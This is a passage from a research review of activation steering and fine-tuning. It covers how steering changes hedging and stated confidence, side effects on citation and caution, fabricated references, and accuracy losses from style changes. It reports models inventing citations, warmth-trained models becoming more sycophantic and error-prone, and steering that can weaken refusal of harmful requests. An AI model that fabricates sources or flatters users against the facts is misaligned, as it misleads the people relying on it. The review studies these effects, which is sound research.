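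An LLM judge had chosen the examples and scored the results, so the direction might have captured some other property that the judge wrongly scored as uncertainty. To check, Ji and colleagues built another direction using a text encoder to compare answers with stock phrases such as "I simply don't know". Steering Llama with this direction on TriviaQA also raised the judge's uncertainty scores.

It is less clear that the direction represents only hedging. The certain and uncertain groups contained different questions, and the uncertain ones were probably harder or more obscure, so a difference of means would also reflect how the questions differed. In the calibration experiments, an answer counted as uncertain only if V was at least 0.9. "I'm not really sure about this" has a V of only 0.4 in the judge's examples, so the uncertain group must have consisted largely of answers that declined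 to answer the question. The resulting direction may represent refusal as much as hedging.

Different kinds of uncertainty may also have their own directions. *U-Space* (2026) describes four such directions, including one for ambiguity, and reports that steering a model along the ambiguity direction while it reasoned made it lose confidence in the steered passage.

Expressed uncertainty was only moderately related to semantic uncertainty. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. Averaged over the three sets, it was 0.34 for Llama, 0.28 for Mistral and 0.32 for Qwen2.5. The PopQA figure exaggerates the mismatch because the model refused 31.0% of its questions every time, and consistent refusals combine high expressed uncertainty with low semantic uncertainty. Only 3.2% of NQ-Open questions were like this, so its correlation is a fairer guide.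 The average correlation was 0.60 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, so the mismatch may shrink as models improve.

### Matching the strength to the question

Steering every answer equally would not correct this mismatch, because some answers need more doubt and others need none. Ji and colleagues therefore chose a separate strength for each question x,

α(x) = clip(H(x)/ln 10 − V(x), 0, α_max).

Dividing the entropy by ln 10 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, like V. The clip function caps α at α_max and replaces negative values with 0, so the method can add doubt to an answer but not remove it. If a question has an entropy of 1.42 and the model's wording expresses an uncertainty of 0.10, then α = 0.62 − 0.10 = 0.52. If all ten sampled answers agree, α is 0 and the answer doesn't change.

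They steered only when a separate detector predicted that the answer was wrong. The detector was a logistic regression on both kinds of uncertainty, because wrong answers often combined confident wording with high entropy. Adding expressed uncertainty raised the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.71 to 0.76 on PopQA but only from 0.792 to 0.797 on TriviaQA.

The table gives the percentage of questions with each outcome before and after steering, averaged over the three question sets. Before steering, nearly all wrong answers were confident.

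| Model | Right | Refused | Wrong and confident | Wrong but hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 32.4 → 22.3 | 0 → 3.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 46.9 → 29.1 | 0 → 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 48.1 → 34.6 | 0 → 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 29.7 → 23.5 | 0 → 3.5 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 points. About two-thirds of that fall came from refusals and a third from wrong answers that gained a hedge. Right answers also fell by 2.1 points, so the model lost about one right answer for every three wrong ones it stopped giving. That tradeoff might suit medical questions better than trivia questions.

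In one example, the unsteered model correctly named the Harlem River when asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East River. With steering at α = 0.70, its answer expressed uncertainty but still gave the right name. At α = 1.4, it responded only that it could not verify the name. Steering first made the answer less confident and then removed it, without adding any knowledge.

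The treatment also raised the average correlation between expressed and semantic uncertainty on Llama 3.1 8B from 0.34 to 0.55. Part of this increase is built in, because the method uses semantic uncertainty to decide how much doubt to add. Average expressed uncertainty also rose more for wrong answers (from 0.49 to 0.61) than for right ones (from 0.17 to 0.20), which is more independent evidence that the added doubt fell mostly on errors.

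Ji and colleagues also tried adding random vectors of the same strength whenever the detector predicted an error. The table gives the resulting percentages of confident wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Question set | No steering | Random vector | Hedging direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3 | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| NQ-Open | 40.2 | 35.2 | 26.2 |
| PopQA | 33.7 | 28.8 | 21.6 |

On TriviaQA, random vectors produced most of the improvement that the hedging direction did, perhaps because any disturbance to the model can change some of its less certain answers. The hedging direction clearly outperformed random vectors on the other two datasets.

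The sampled answers and the detector determined where to hedge, and the direction was used to add doubt. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method with a similar split. It measures the model's confidence in each claim, chooses a matching hedge from a table, and rewrites the answer without changing what it asserts. Both methods were built to make hedges informative, whereas a style vector has no step for determining where to hedge.

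### Confidence on request

Models have some information about when they are likely to be wrong. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the position of an activation along the probe's direction correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence, from 0 to 100, that the model stated when asked. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer.

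This fits the idea that confident wording and knowledge are separate, but the angle depended on the method. The probes used activations from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a rating. When Miao and Ungar computed differences of means for accuracy and confidence from the rating prompt, the cosine similarity reached 0.26. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. A single angle is therefore weak evidence of how two properties are related in a model.

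Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose a steering strength for each question, much as Ji and colleagues used entropy. On mathematics problems, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 14.9 points to 3.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B. These results are for numerical ratings that models of 7 or 8 billion parameters gave separately from their solutions. Steering hedges within a long answer would be harder.

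Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found a closer connection between a model's stated confidence and its assessment of the answer. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier, and asked it to choose a confidence category. They then copied the activation just after the answer from a high-confidence trial into the same position in a low-confidence trial. This raised the stated confidence, although the question and answer had not changed, and the reverse swap lowered it.

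Activations at that position also predicted stated confidence better than the answer's token probabilities alone. None of the answers contained hedging words, so the model could not have inferred its confidence from its own wording. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its answer automatically and retrieves the result when asked.

Gemma's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.71. The hedges that Sadi and colleagues counted reached 0.56, but on different questions and mostly different models, so the comparison is rough. The gap suggests that models' stated confidence reflects more of their information about likely errors than the wording of their ordinary answers does.

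### Hedges as part of a register

A register has a typical rate of hedging, which can change for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that the rate of words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, after language models came into wide use. Its researchers suspect that AI-assisted writing removes these words. A steering vector built from these recent abstracts might add very few hedges, while one built from another field's articles might add many.

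Prose can also sound careful without qualifying any particular claim. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) calls this "performed hesitancy" and distinguishes it from markers that limit a claim or point to evidence. In Bakhshi's collection of 225 essays, performed hesitancy was twice as dense in those written by language models as in those written by humans. But the models were prompted to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, which could explain much of the difference. Bakhshi also classifies markers as genuine by their form alone, so "some studies suggest" counts as genuine whether or not the studies exist.

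Extra hedges could make a model's answers less informative. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, about 44% of attempted answers were wrong, compared with 64% of hedged answers. If a formality vector added a hedge to half of the unhedged answers, regardless of whether they were right, the models would hedge 62% of their wrong answers and 56% of their right ones. Hedged answers would be wrong only 47% of the time, barely more often than answers overall, although the text would look far more cautious.

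No published study appears to compare a direction for formality or academic register with a direction for hedging, either by the angle between them or by their effects. The nearest work on wording is *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components* (Tsujimura and Tagade, 2025), which found that assertiveness in Llama 3.2 models splits into an emotional and a logical component at right angles to each other. Steering with the emotional component affected prediction accuracy broadly, while steering with the logical component had more local effects. Assertiveness is roughly the opposite of hedging, but neither component is a register.

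A formality vector could be at right angles to the hedging direction and still change how often a model hedges. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward dozens of behaviours and found that the similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. For some pairs, such as thoroughness and the disclosure of uncertainty, the sign of the side effect depended on which behaviour was steered, although the angle between the two directions is the same either way. To find out whether the hedges were informative, a researcher would have to steer a model with the formality vector and count its hedges separately on right and wrong answers.

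## When a style is steered, do citation and caution move with it?

Steering a model to be more thorough can also make it disclose more uncertainty, so a norm can change along with the manner of an answer. Ong and colleagues found this by measuring how steering each of dozens of behaviours affected all the others. Much of what they found reflects one general shift between elaborate and brief answers. But they did not include formality, and they scored whether an answer names a source without checking that the source exists. No published study appears to have steered a model toward a style and then looked up the works it cites.

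### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues steered three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their 67 behaviours range from humour and punchy advertising copy to writing unit tests and declining risky requests. For each behaviour, they took about 50 pairs of prompts, one calling for the behaviour and the other suppressing it, and computed the difference in mean activations at the last prompt token. They then added this difference to the activations at every token, at one layer near the middle of the model.

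A behaviour can change only if the request gives it a chance to appear, so the team used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests (such as "Book me a flight"), coding problems, questions about a supplied document, messages from upset users, creative writing, and requests on the border of being harmful. For each of the 67 behaviours, they generated 20 answers to each of the 96 prompts, four at each of five steering strengths, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model. An LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on every behaviour, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

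The results form a *cross-effect matrix*, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. To compute an entry, Ong and colleagues first fitted a straight line for each prompt, relating the score s to the steering strength α. The slope of the line is

β = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²,

where ᾱ is the average strength. They averaged the slopes over all the prompts to get the entry M, and multiplied it by w, the width of the range of strengths:

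Δ = wM.

Suppose someone steers humour at strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the scores for explicit citation on one prompt are 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The slope is −0.1 and the range is 4 wide, so citation falls by 0.4 points from one end to the other. An unsteered answer is in the middle of the range, so the change from it to either end is only about half as large. The range differs between behaviours because the team stopped increasing the strength before the text degenerated.

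| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours that steering reliably changed | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of those side effects, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Side effects larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Steering a typical behaviour changed 22 to 33 others. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative (volunteering suggestions nobody asked for) affected 36 behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine. The median side effect is small on a scale with a three-point range. An average change of 0.25 could mean that every answer became slightly more cautious, or that one answer in twelve rose from the lowest score to the highest while the rest stayed the same.

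The effects are unlikely to be noise. When the team rebuilt the matrix from two separate halves of the prompts, the entries correlated at 0.73 to 0.86. Steering along random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, though this check covered just six entries. Differences between the six prompt sets were much less reproducible, so the matrix is a poor guide to whether a norm weakens more on factual questions than on creative writing. That distinction matters because readers don't expect fiction to cite sources.

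### Styles and norms among the 67 behaviours

Several of the behaviours resemble styles and several resemble norms. The table shows what the judge looked for and whether steering could reliably change the behaviour in Gemma-3-4B.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Steerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Punchy copy | Short, vivid sentences with maximum impact | Yes |
| Humour | Wit, puns or comic framing | Yes |
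| Simplicity for novices | An explanation for beginners, without jargon | Yes |
| Audience adaptation | Vocabulary and register that suit a named audience | Yes |
| Narrative expansion | Sensory detail, atmosphere, characters' inner lives | Yes |
| Tone consistency | One register throughout the answer | Yes |
| Style imitation | A faithful copy of a requested author's or register's style | No |
| Explicit citation | A named source attached to factual claims | Yes |
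| Source seeking | Unprompted pointers to where claims come from | Yes |
| Keeping to the evidence | Claims no stronger than the available evidence | Yes |
| Uncertainty disclosure | Stated confidence, doubts or gaps in knowledge | Yes |
| Numerical caution | Ranges and stated uncertainty instead of false precision | Yes |

Of the behaviours tested, style imitation is the closest to register, and steering it failed the test. The failure may be due more to the test than to the model. To pass, steering had to move a behaviour's score in the right direction on at least one prompt set and never significantly in the wrong direction on any other. Style imitation makes sense only when the user has requested a style, and none of the sample prompts in the paper requests one. Subbiah and colleagues easily steered formal and informal tone. Tone consistency passed, but it isn't a substitute for formality,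 because an answer can be consistently formal or consistently casual.

Ong and colleagues present the full matrices as colour-coded grids and list numbers for the strongest side effects on Gemma-3-4B. Two of these involve style-like behaviours: steering toward analogies raised simplicity for novices by 0.89 points, and steering toward clear explanations of policy lowered punchiness by the same amount. No listed effect connects a style with a norm. Since the list contains the strongest effects for that model, humour or punchy copy can change citation there by at most 0.89 points. Nine in ten of the model's significant side effects were below about 0.44. A moderate effect on citation or caution, in either direction, is therefore still possible.

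The side effects listed for audience adaptation on Gemma-3-4B may be inflated, because the team steered it at 2.5 times the highest strength that a later check found safe.

### Elaboration and terseness

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each of the three matrices. If one pattern explained everything, every entry would be a product,

M = a × b,

where a belongs to the steered behaviour and b to the measured one. Steering any behaviour would then push all the others along the same line, forward or backward. Some of the largest effects on Gemma-3-4B come close to this. Steering initiative raised the use of examples by 0.91 points, and steering toward minimal answers lowered it by 0.92.

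The pattern has initiative, examples and explanations that build up from the basics at one end, and punchy copy and minimal answers at the other. Ong and colleagues call this a trade-off between elaboration and terseness. A style that makes answers more elaborate could therefore also add more hedges and sources, as the length and elaboration account predicts.

Formality has no obvious place on this line, because formal writing can be elaborate, as in a textbook, or terse, as in a legal notice or a scientific abstract. A formality vector built from textbooks might therefore make a model explain more and disclose more doubt, while one built from abstracts might make it do less of both.

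Ong and colleagues checked the role of length in two main ways. They first tried to predict each side effect from how much steering lengthened the answers and how sensitive the measured behaviour was to length. This explained only 11% to 19% of the variation. They then used unsteered answers to estimate how each score changes with length, subtracted this estimate from the scores of the steered answers, and recomputed the matrix. The dominant pattern's share of the variance rose from 56–65% to 71–76%, so the judge's scores evidently reflected more than length.

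A rise in citation or caution could still come from longer answers, because neither check kept answers the same length while the model was steered. The behaviours that pushed hardest along the dominant pattern also lengthened answers most, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.94. The second check can also miss the effect of length on norms that seldom appear without steering. If unsteered answers almost never name a source, however long they are, the estimated effect of length on citation will be close to zero. Subtracting it would change almost nothing, even if steering had simply added a paragraph with references in it.

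The dominant pattern accounts for about two-thirds of the total squared size of the significant side effects, but 43% to 50% of the individual effects come more from what remains after removing it, and at least 80% keep their sign without it. A formal style could therefore affect hedging in a way that has little to do with elaboration.

Other work has found the same kind of overlap. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for five traits of an AI agent, and every one of them mainly made the model act more on its own and defer less to the user. The vector for risk calibration, the trait nearest to caution, moved autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and its own target by only 0.40, so a vector's name is a poor guide to what it will change most. The vectors still differed in which tools they led the model to use. The autonomy vector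 led it to search the web and run code about equally often, whereas the tool-use vector led it almost entirely to web searches. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) reports a similar entanglement of conciseness with expertise.

### Thoroughness and uncertainty

Ong and colleagues report one effect on a norm expressed in words, the disclosure of uncertainty. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness increased uncertainty disclosure, but steering it toward uncertainty disclosure made answers less thorough. Both effects were statistically significant and held up on retesting.

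One plausible explanation is that a thorough answer covers everything relevant, including what nobody knows, but a model pushed to talk about its doubts may fill its answer with them and leave out the substance. For example, it might write "I can't be sure which treatment is best" instead of describing the treatments. The team did not test this explanation.

Such reversals are fairly common. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A stricter test of each pair confirmed all 39 cases on Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 testable cases on Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 on Qwen2.5-7B.

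Steering toward hedging might make text more formal, because careful prose often is, even if steering toward formality makes the model hedge less. Only steering toward formality would show how changing the style affects norms.

### Forecasting side effects

In Ong and colleagues' tests, the angle between two steering directions poorly predicted their side effects, although researchers often use it for this purpose, expecting similar directions to have similar effects. Cosine similarity explained about 6% of the variation in side effects on Gemma-3-4B, 1% on Gemma-3-12B and 19% on Qwen2.5-7B. Adjusted versions explained at most 23%, but the best adjustment differed between models, and choosing it required measuring the side effects directly.

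Reversals like the one between thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure explain part of this failure, because the angle between two directions is the same whichever behaviour is steered. But most pairs that affect each other do so with the same sign, so reversals cannot explain all of it. The layers after the point of steering also transform the added vector, so two directions that are at right angles when they enter those layers may not be when they leave.

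The team built a forecast that takes this into account. They recorded activations from between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model, and fitted a linear map W that predicts an activation four to five layers later from the activation at the steering layer. They also trained a linear probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

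(Wvᵢ) · rⱼ,

where vᵢ is the steering direction. In words, W estimates what the added vector will have become by the later layer, and the probe measures how much of behaviour j it then contains.

Suppose the direction for thoroughness is (1, 0) and the direction for uncertainty disclosure is (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0, which would imply that steering one has no effect on the other. Suppose also that W turns the first into (1, 0.5) and the second into (−0.3, 1), and that the probe for thoroughness measures the first coordinate and the probe for uncertainty measures the second. Steering thoroughness should then raise uncertainty disclosure by 0.5, and steering uncertainty disclosure should lower thoroughness by 0.3.

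The forecast ranked the affected behaviours better than the plain angle did when tested on behaviours whose side effects it had not been given. Its average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the angle. These figures cover only behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. With all 67 behaviours included, the forecast's correlation was 0.22 to 0.30.

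The forecast is less impressive at predicting whether a behaviour will rise or fall. Among the tenth of effects that it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time, but the plain angle was right 66% to 75% of the time on its own strongest predictions. On matched comparisons, the difference between the forecast and the plain angle could be due to chance. The forecast's practical advantage is that it works for any behaviour that a probe can detect, including those that nobody has managed to steer.

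Neither method was best at predicting the size of an effect. The behaviour being measured explained 34% to 49% of the variation in size, while the behaviour being steered explained only 5% to 15%. So some behaviours change under almost any steering. If hedging is one of them, we would learn little about formality from increased hedging under a formality vector unless vectors for unrelated behaviours changed hedging less.

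In principle, one could apply the same calculation to a formality vector, with probes for citation and caution, before generating any steered text. But with correlations of this size, the prediction for one pair would be weak evidence. Ong and colleagues consider the forecasts more reliable for a whole profile of side effects than for any single side effect.

### What the judge can detect

The judge receives the user's request, the answer and a scoring guide, but it cannot look anything up. It can therefore give high scores to an invented "Smith (2019)" for explicit citation and to badly placed doubts for uncertainty disclosure.

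Keeping to the evidence is closer to a practice. When the prompt supplies a passage about tardigrades and asks how they survive drying out, the judge can check the answer against the passage. On most other prompts, it can rely only on its own knowledge and the answer's tone. Steering toward thoroughness increases uncertainty disclosure, which is a visible sign of caution, but this may or may not reflect a change in practice.

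On a subset of answers, scores from a second judge, Qwen-3.6-27B, had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's. But both models could give high scores to text that merely sounds careful, so agreement with people would be more informative. One of the paper's authors rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours by correcting ratings that a language model had drafted, without seeing the judge's scores. Agreement met the team's criterion, a correlation of at least 0.70, for only four behaviours, none of which is a norm about evidence or sources: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for novices and the use of analogies. For one of the other behaviours, the correlation was 0.30.

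Tests with known answers avoid some of these problems. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, used 17 datasets to measure the side effects of steering three models away from bias or invented facts, or toward harmful answers. They summarised the side effects as

√(average of (steered score − original score)²),

which treats an improvement and a deterioration of the same size alike. Average side effects on reasoning stayed below 2% throughout, while those on social behaviours, such as agreeing uncritically with the user, were much larger in some models. The direction could also depend on the model. Steering against answers that contradict a supplied text moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right. More generally, steering toward a harmless behaviour or output style can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.

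Siu and colleagues did not steer any styles, so their results provide little evidence about formality. The results are still a reason to be cautious about generalising from one model, since a formality vector that made one model more careful might make another less careful.

### Real and invented sources

The closest evidence on whether citations are real comes from a different kind of intervention. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models list references on 50 computer science topics without a search engine. They checked about 108,000 references against OpenAlex, a database of published research, and used a language model with web search to resolve unclear cases. Two experts agreed with 93% of a sample of the labels. The models did badly, especially on author names, which were right in only 3% to 20% of references, depending on the model and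 how many references it had to list.

The prompts asked for eight citation formats, including APA and MLA, and accuracy differed by less than four percentage points between any two. This is weak evidence that wording and truth are separate, because a citation format is a set of rules for punctuation and order, which is much narrower than a register. Chen and colleagues also made the models put every reference into the same five labelled fields, so asking for APA or MLA could hardly change how the output looked.

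They then trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to detect errors in each field of a reference. A probe trained on one field detected errors in that field well (AUC 0.81 to 0.92) but performed near chance on the others (0.46 to 0.59). If the model represents title errors and author errors separately, a formality vector would have no single "real citation" direction to overlap with. The evidence for separate representations is limited, though, because names and titles are different kinds of text, and a probe trained on one might fail on the other even if the model also had a representation common to both.

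For the intervention, the team selected 30 to 224 neurons per field whose activity predicted errors, out of about 1.8 million. They multiplied these neurons' activity by a factor while the model wrote new references. This is related to activation steering, but it rescales existing activity instead of adding a direction. The table gives the percentage of correct references in the field whose neurons they changed. The last column is a control in which they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

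| Field | No change | Neurons switched off | Neurons amplified fourfold | Random neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI (a work's permanent identifier) | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Amplifying the neurons made every field less accurate, but the team ran no matching control that amplified random neurons, so some of this may be general damage. For instance, amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero. The gains from switching neurons off are even less certain. Accuracy improved for titles and authors but not for years or venues, and each condition used only about 100 references, so a six-point gain is about six references.

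Even so, the experiment shows that references can be correctly formatted but inaccurate. With the neurons amplified, 99% of outputs still had the required structure of title, authors, venue, year and DOI. A judge that looked only for named sources could have rated these references as highly as the originals, although nearly all the titles were wrong in the worst condition.

Whether a model cites anything depends heavily on the request. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, prompted ten commercial models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, for references in four academic fields. He searched three databases for each of the 69,557 citations they produced and found no close enough match for 11.4% of GPT-5-mini's and 56.8% of Haiku 4.5's, with the other models in between. These rates slightly overstate how often the models invented references, because a further check of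 75 references classed as invented found that eight were real.

When Naser put the same topics to the models without asking for references, none of their 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. His software counted a citation only if it had at least two of three parts: an author and year, a journal or conference name, and a DOI or volume and page numbers. It would not have counted a phrase such as "a Harvard study found", though Ong and colleagues' judge might have given it some credit. An experiment on ordinary questions would therefore start with almost no formal citations, and a formality vector might add loose attributions long before it added citations that a reader could check.

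Every model also invented more references when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work, with an overall gap of 19 percentage points. Older, famous papers probably appear more often in training data. If a vector built from new research articles led a model to cite newer work, it could also increase the number of invented references, even if it didn't change how carefully the model handled sources in general.

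Counting named sources could thus give the wrong answer about steering. Suppose an unsteered model names four sources across ten answers, three of them real, and a formality vector raises this to twelve, five of them real. The judge's score for explicit citation and the number of real sources would both go up. But the number of invented sources would rise from one to seven, and the share of named sources that exist would fall from 75% to 42%. Some of the five real sources might also fail to support the claims they are cited for, which a database search would not reveal.

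## Does a change of style make answers less accurate?

Changing a model's style can make its answers less accurate, but the reason seems to depend on the method. Steering produces errors mainly when it is strong enough to damage the text in general. Training a model to be warm makes it wrong more often while leaving its knowledge mostly intact, which looks more like a changed norm. Instructions to hedge or write plainly make answers less complete but don't necessarily add errors. Only the steering experiments test activation directions. The training and prompting experiments show that a style and a norm can change together, but not that adding one direction would change both.

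### Steering summaries toward simple or complex language

Errors in a summary are easy to check against the source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 open models as the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. Of the properties they steered, readability (how simple or complex the language is) was the closest to register. The readability vector came from pairs of summaries of the same article, one simple and one sophisticated, so the summaries in each pair differed little in subject matter.

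An LLM judge scored samples of the summaries from 0 to 1. Braun and colleagues don't say which property they steered in this comparison, but it appears to be readability, because simplicity changed. Negative steering strengths push the summaries toward complex language, and positive ones push them toward simple language.

| Steering strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
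| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

At a strength of −1, the language changed from mostly simple to very complex, while faithfulness fell by only 0.04. Doubling the strength changed the style little further, but fluency dropped sharply and faithfulness fell to about 0.7. This looks like general damage, because faithfulness fell by almost the same amount whether the model was steered toward complex or simple language. If complex language made the model more careful and simple language made it less careful, faithfulness should have risen in one direction and fallen in the other.

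Human checks of news summaries gave similar results, though on small samples. In 25 unsteered summaries by Llama 3.2 1B, evaluators found four contradictions of the source. Steering at a strength of 1.5 produced seven contradictions with complex language and five with simple language. Differences this small could easily be chance. Steering toward negative sentiment produced ten contradictions, and toward positive sentiment nine. The larger Llama 3.1 8B made fewer errors, with one contradiction in the unsteered summaries, two with complex language and three with negative sentiment.

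Sentiment steering may do more harm because it conflicts with the content. One article reported that people had criticised Finnair over its statements about flying in Ukrainian airspace. When steered toward positive sentiment, the small model wrote that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". A cheerful summary of bad news has to omit or invent something. A simple or complex summary can report the same facts, and formality is more like readability in this respect. A vector for fantasy or sports writing may be more like sentiment because it carries subject matter.

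Complex language can still distort a claim more subtly, by making it stronger than the source supports. One example combined readability steering at a strength of −1 with a prompt for complex language. The source article reported a warning that the United States would cause a global economic disaster unless politicians raised the debt limit. The complex summary opened by saying the country "is precipitating a global economic calamity", which turned the warning into a fact. The summary steered and prompted toward simplicity kept the condition. This is a single example, and the prompt, rather than the steering, may have caused the change.

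Two other findings fit the explanation that strong steering damages text in general. Strong steering damaged text from larger models less than text from smaller ones. When the researchers skipped steering at tokens where the activations had already passed the average for the target style, quality fell less, but the style was also weaker. Prompts for simple or complex language hardly affected the quality of the summaries.

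### Steering on a knowledge test

A summary tests whether a model stays faithful to a given text, but most factual questions depend on what the model has learned. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested 14 styles on 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B explain their reasoning before choosing an answer.

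The team steered the model with Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire. It takes a description of a style, generates examples with and without that style, finds the sparse autoencoder features that distinguish them, and chooses new values for those features. The team compared Auto Steer with a prompt that asked for the style, with both methods together, and with no request for a style. An LLM judge rated style and coherence on five-point scales.

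| | No request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B: target style | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 8B: coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 8B: correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B: target style | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 70B: coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 70B: correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

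The drop in accuracy varied widely between styles, which the averages don't show. Steering Llama 8B to be "educational and accessible" cut its accuracy from 66.1% to 24.7%, about the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy fell to 32.2% with a humorous style and 33.3% with an emotional one, but only to 60.8% with a concise style and 61.4% with a persuasive one.

The educational result may reflect incoherent answers rather than a model becoming careless with facts when it writes for beginners. Educational answers averaged 1.7 out of 5 for coherence, and humorous ones 1.4, so many of them barely made sense.

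The scoring adds to the problem, because answers without a valid tag counted as wrong. Suppose steering left the model's knowledge untouched but stopped it from giving a validly tagged answer to 107 of the 171 questions. If it got 66.1% of the other 64 right, its overall accuracy would be about 25%, almost exactly the educational result.

Across all the responses, coherence and accuracy correlated at about 0.3 on both models. The least coherent answers were right 30–35% of the time, and the most coherent ones 70–90%. This is consistent with steering damaging the text in general, although a correlation of that size leaves room for other causes. Comparing only the coherent answers would be a better test. If coherent educational answers were wrong more often than coherent unsteered ones, damage to the text could not be the whole explanation.

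Combining steering with prompting gives further evidence that steering did not change the model's norms. On Llama 8B, the combination produced more of the target style than steering alone, yet accuracy was 6.6 points higher. If the style itself made the model careless, a stronger style should have lowered accuracy more. The harm also varied between models. On Llama 70B, accuracy was 36.3% with the motivational style and 62.0% with the educational style, which suggests that much depends on which features Auto Steer changes.

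Prompts for the same styles didn't reduce accuracy, but this is weak evidence that the styles are harmless, because on average the prompts hardly changed the style scores, especially on Llama 70B.

The study provides even less evidence about formality. "Professional and formal" was one of the 14 styles, but the unsteered answers already scored 4.9 out of 5 for it, so steering had almost no room to increase it. Sprejer and colleagues also tested only the tool's default strength. The readability results suggest that weaker steering could change a style with much less loss of accuracy, though the two studies used different kinds of steering and different tasks.

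### Training for warmth

Fine-tuning for warmth provides better evidence that a style and a norm can change together. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten responses.

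They tested the original and warm models on open-ended questions with known answers. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. Warmth training multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.5.

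Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other possible causes.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of knowledge or skill | MMLU and school mathematics problems | Similar scores, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU |
| Weaker safeguards | Harmful requests | Similar refusal rates |
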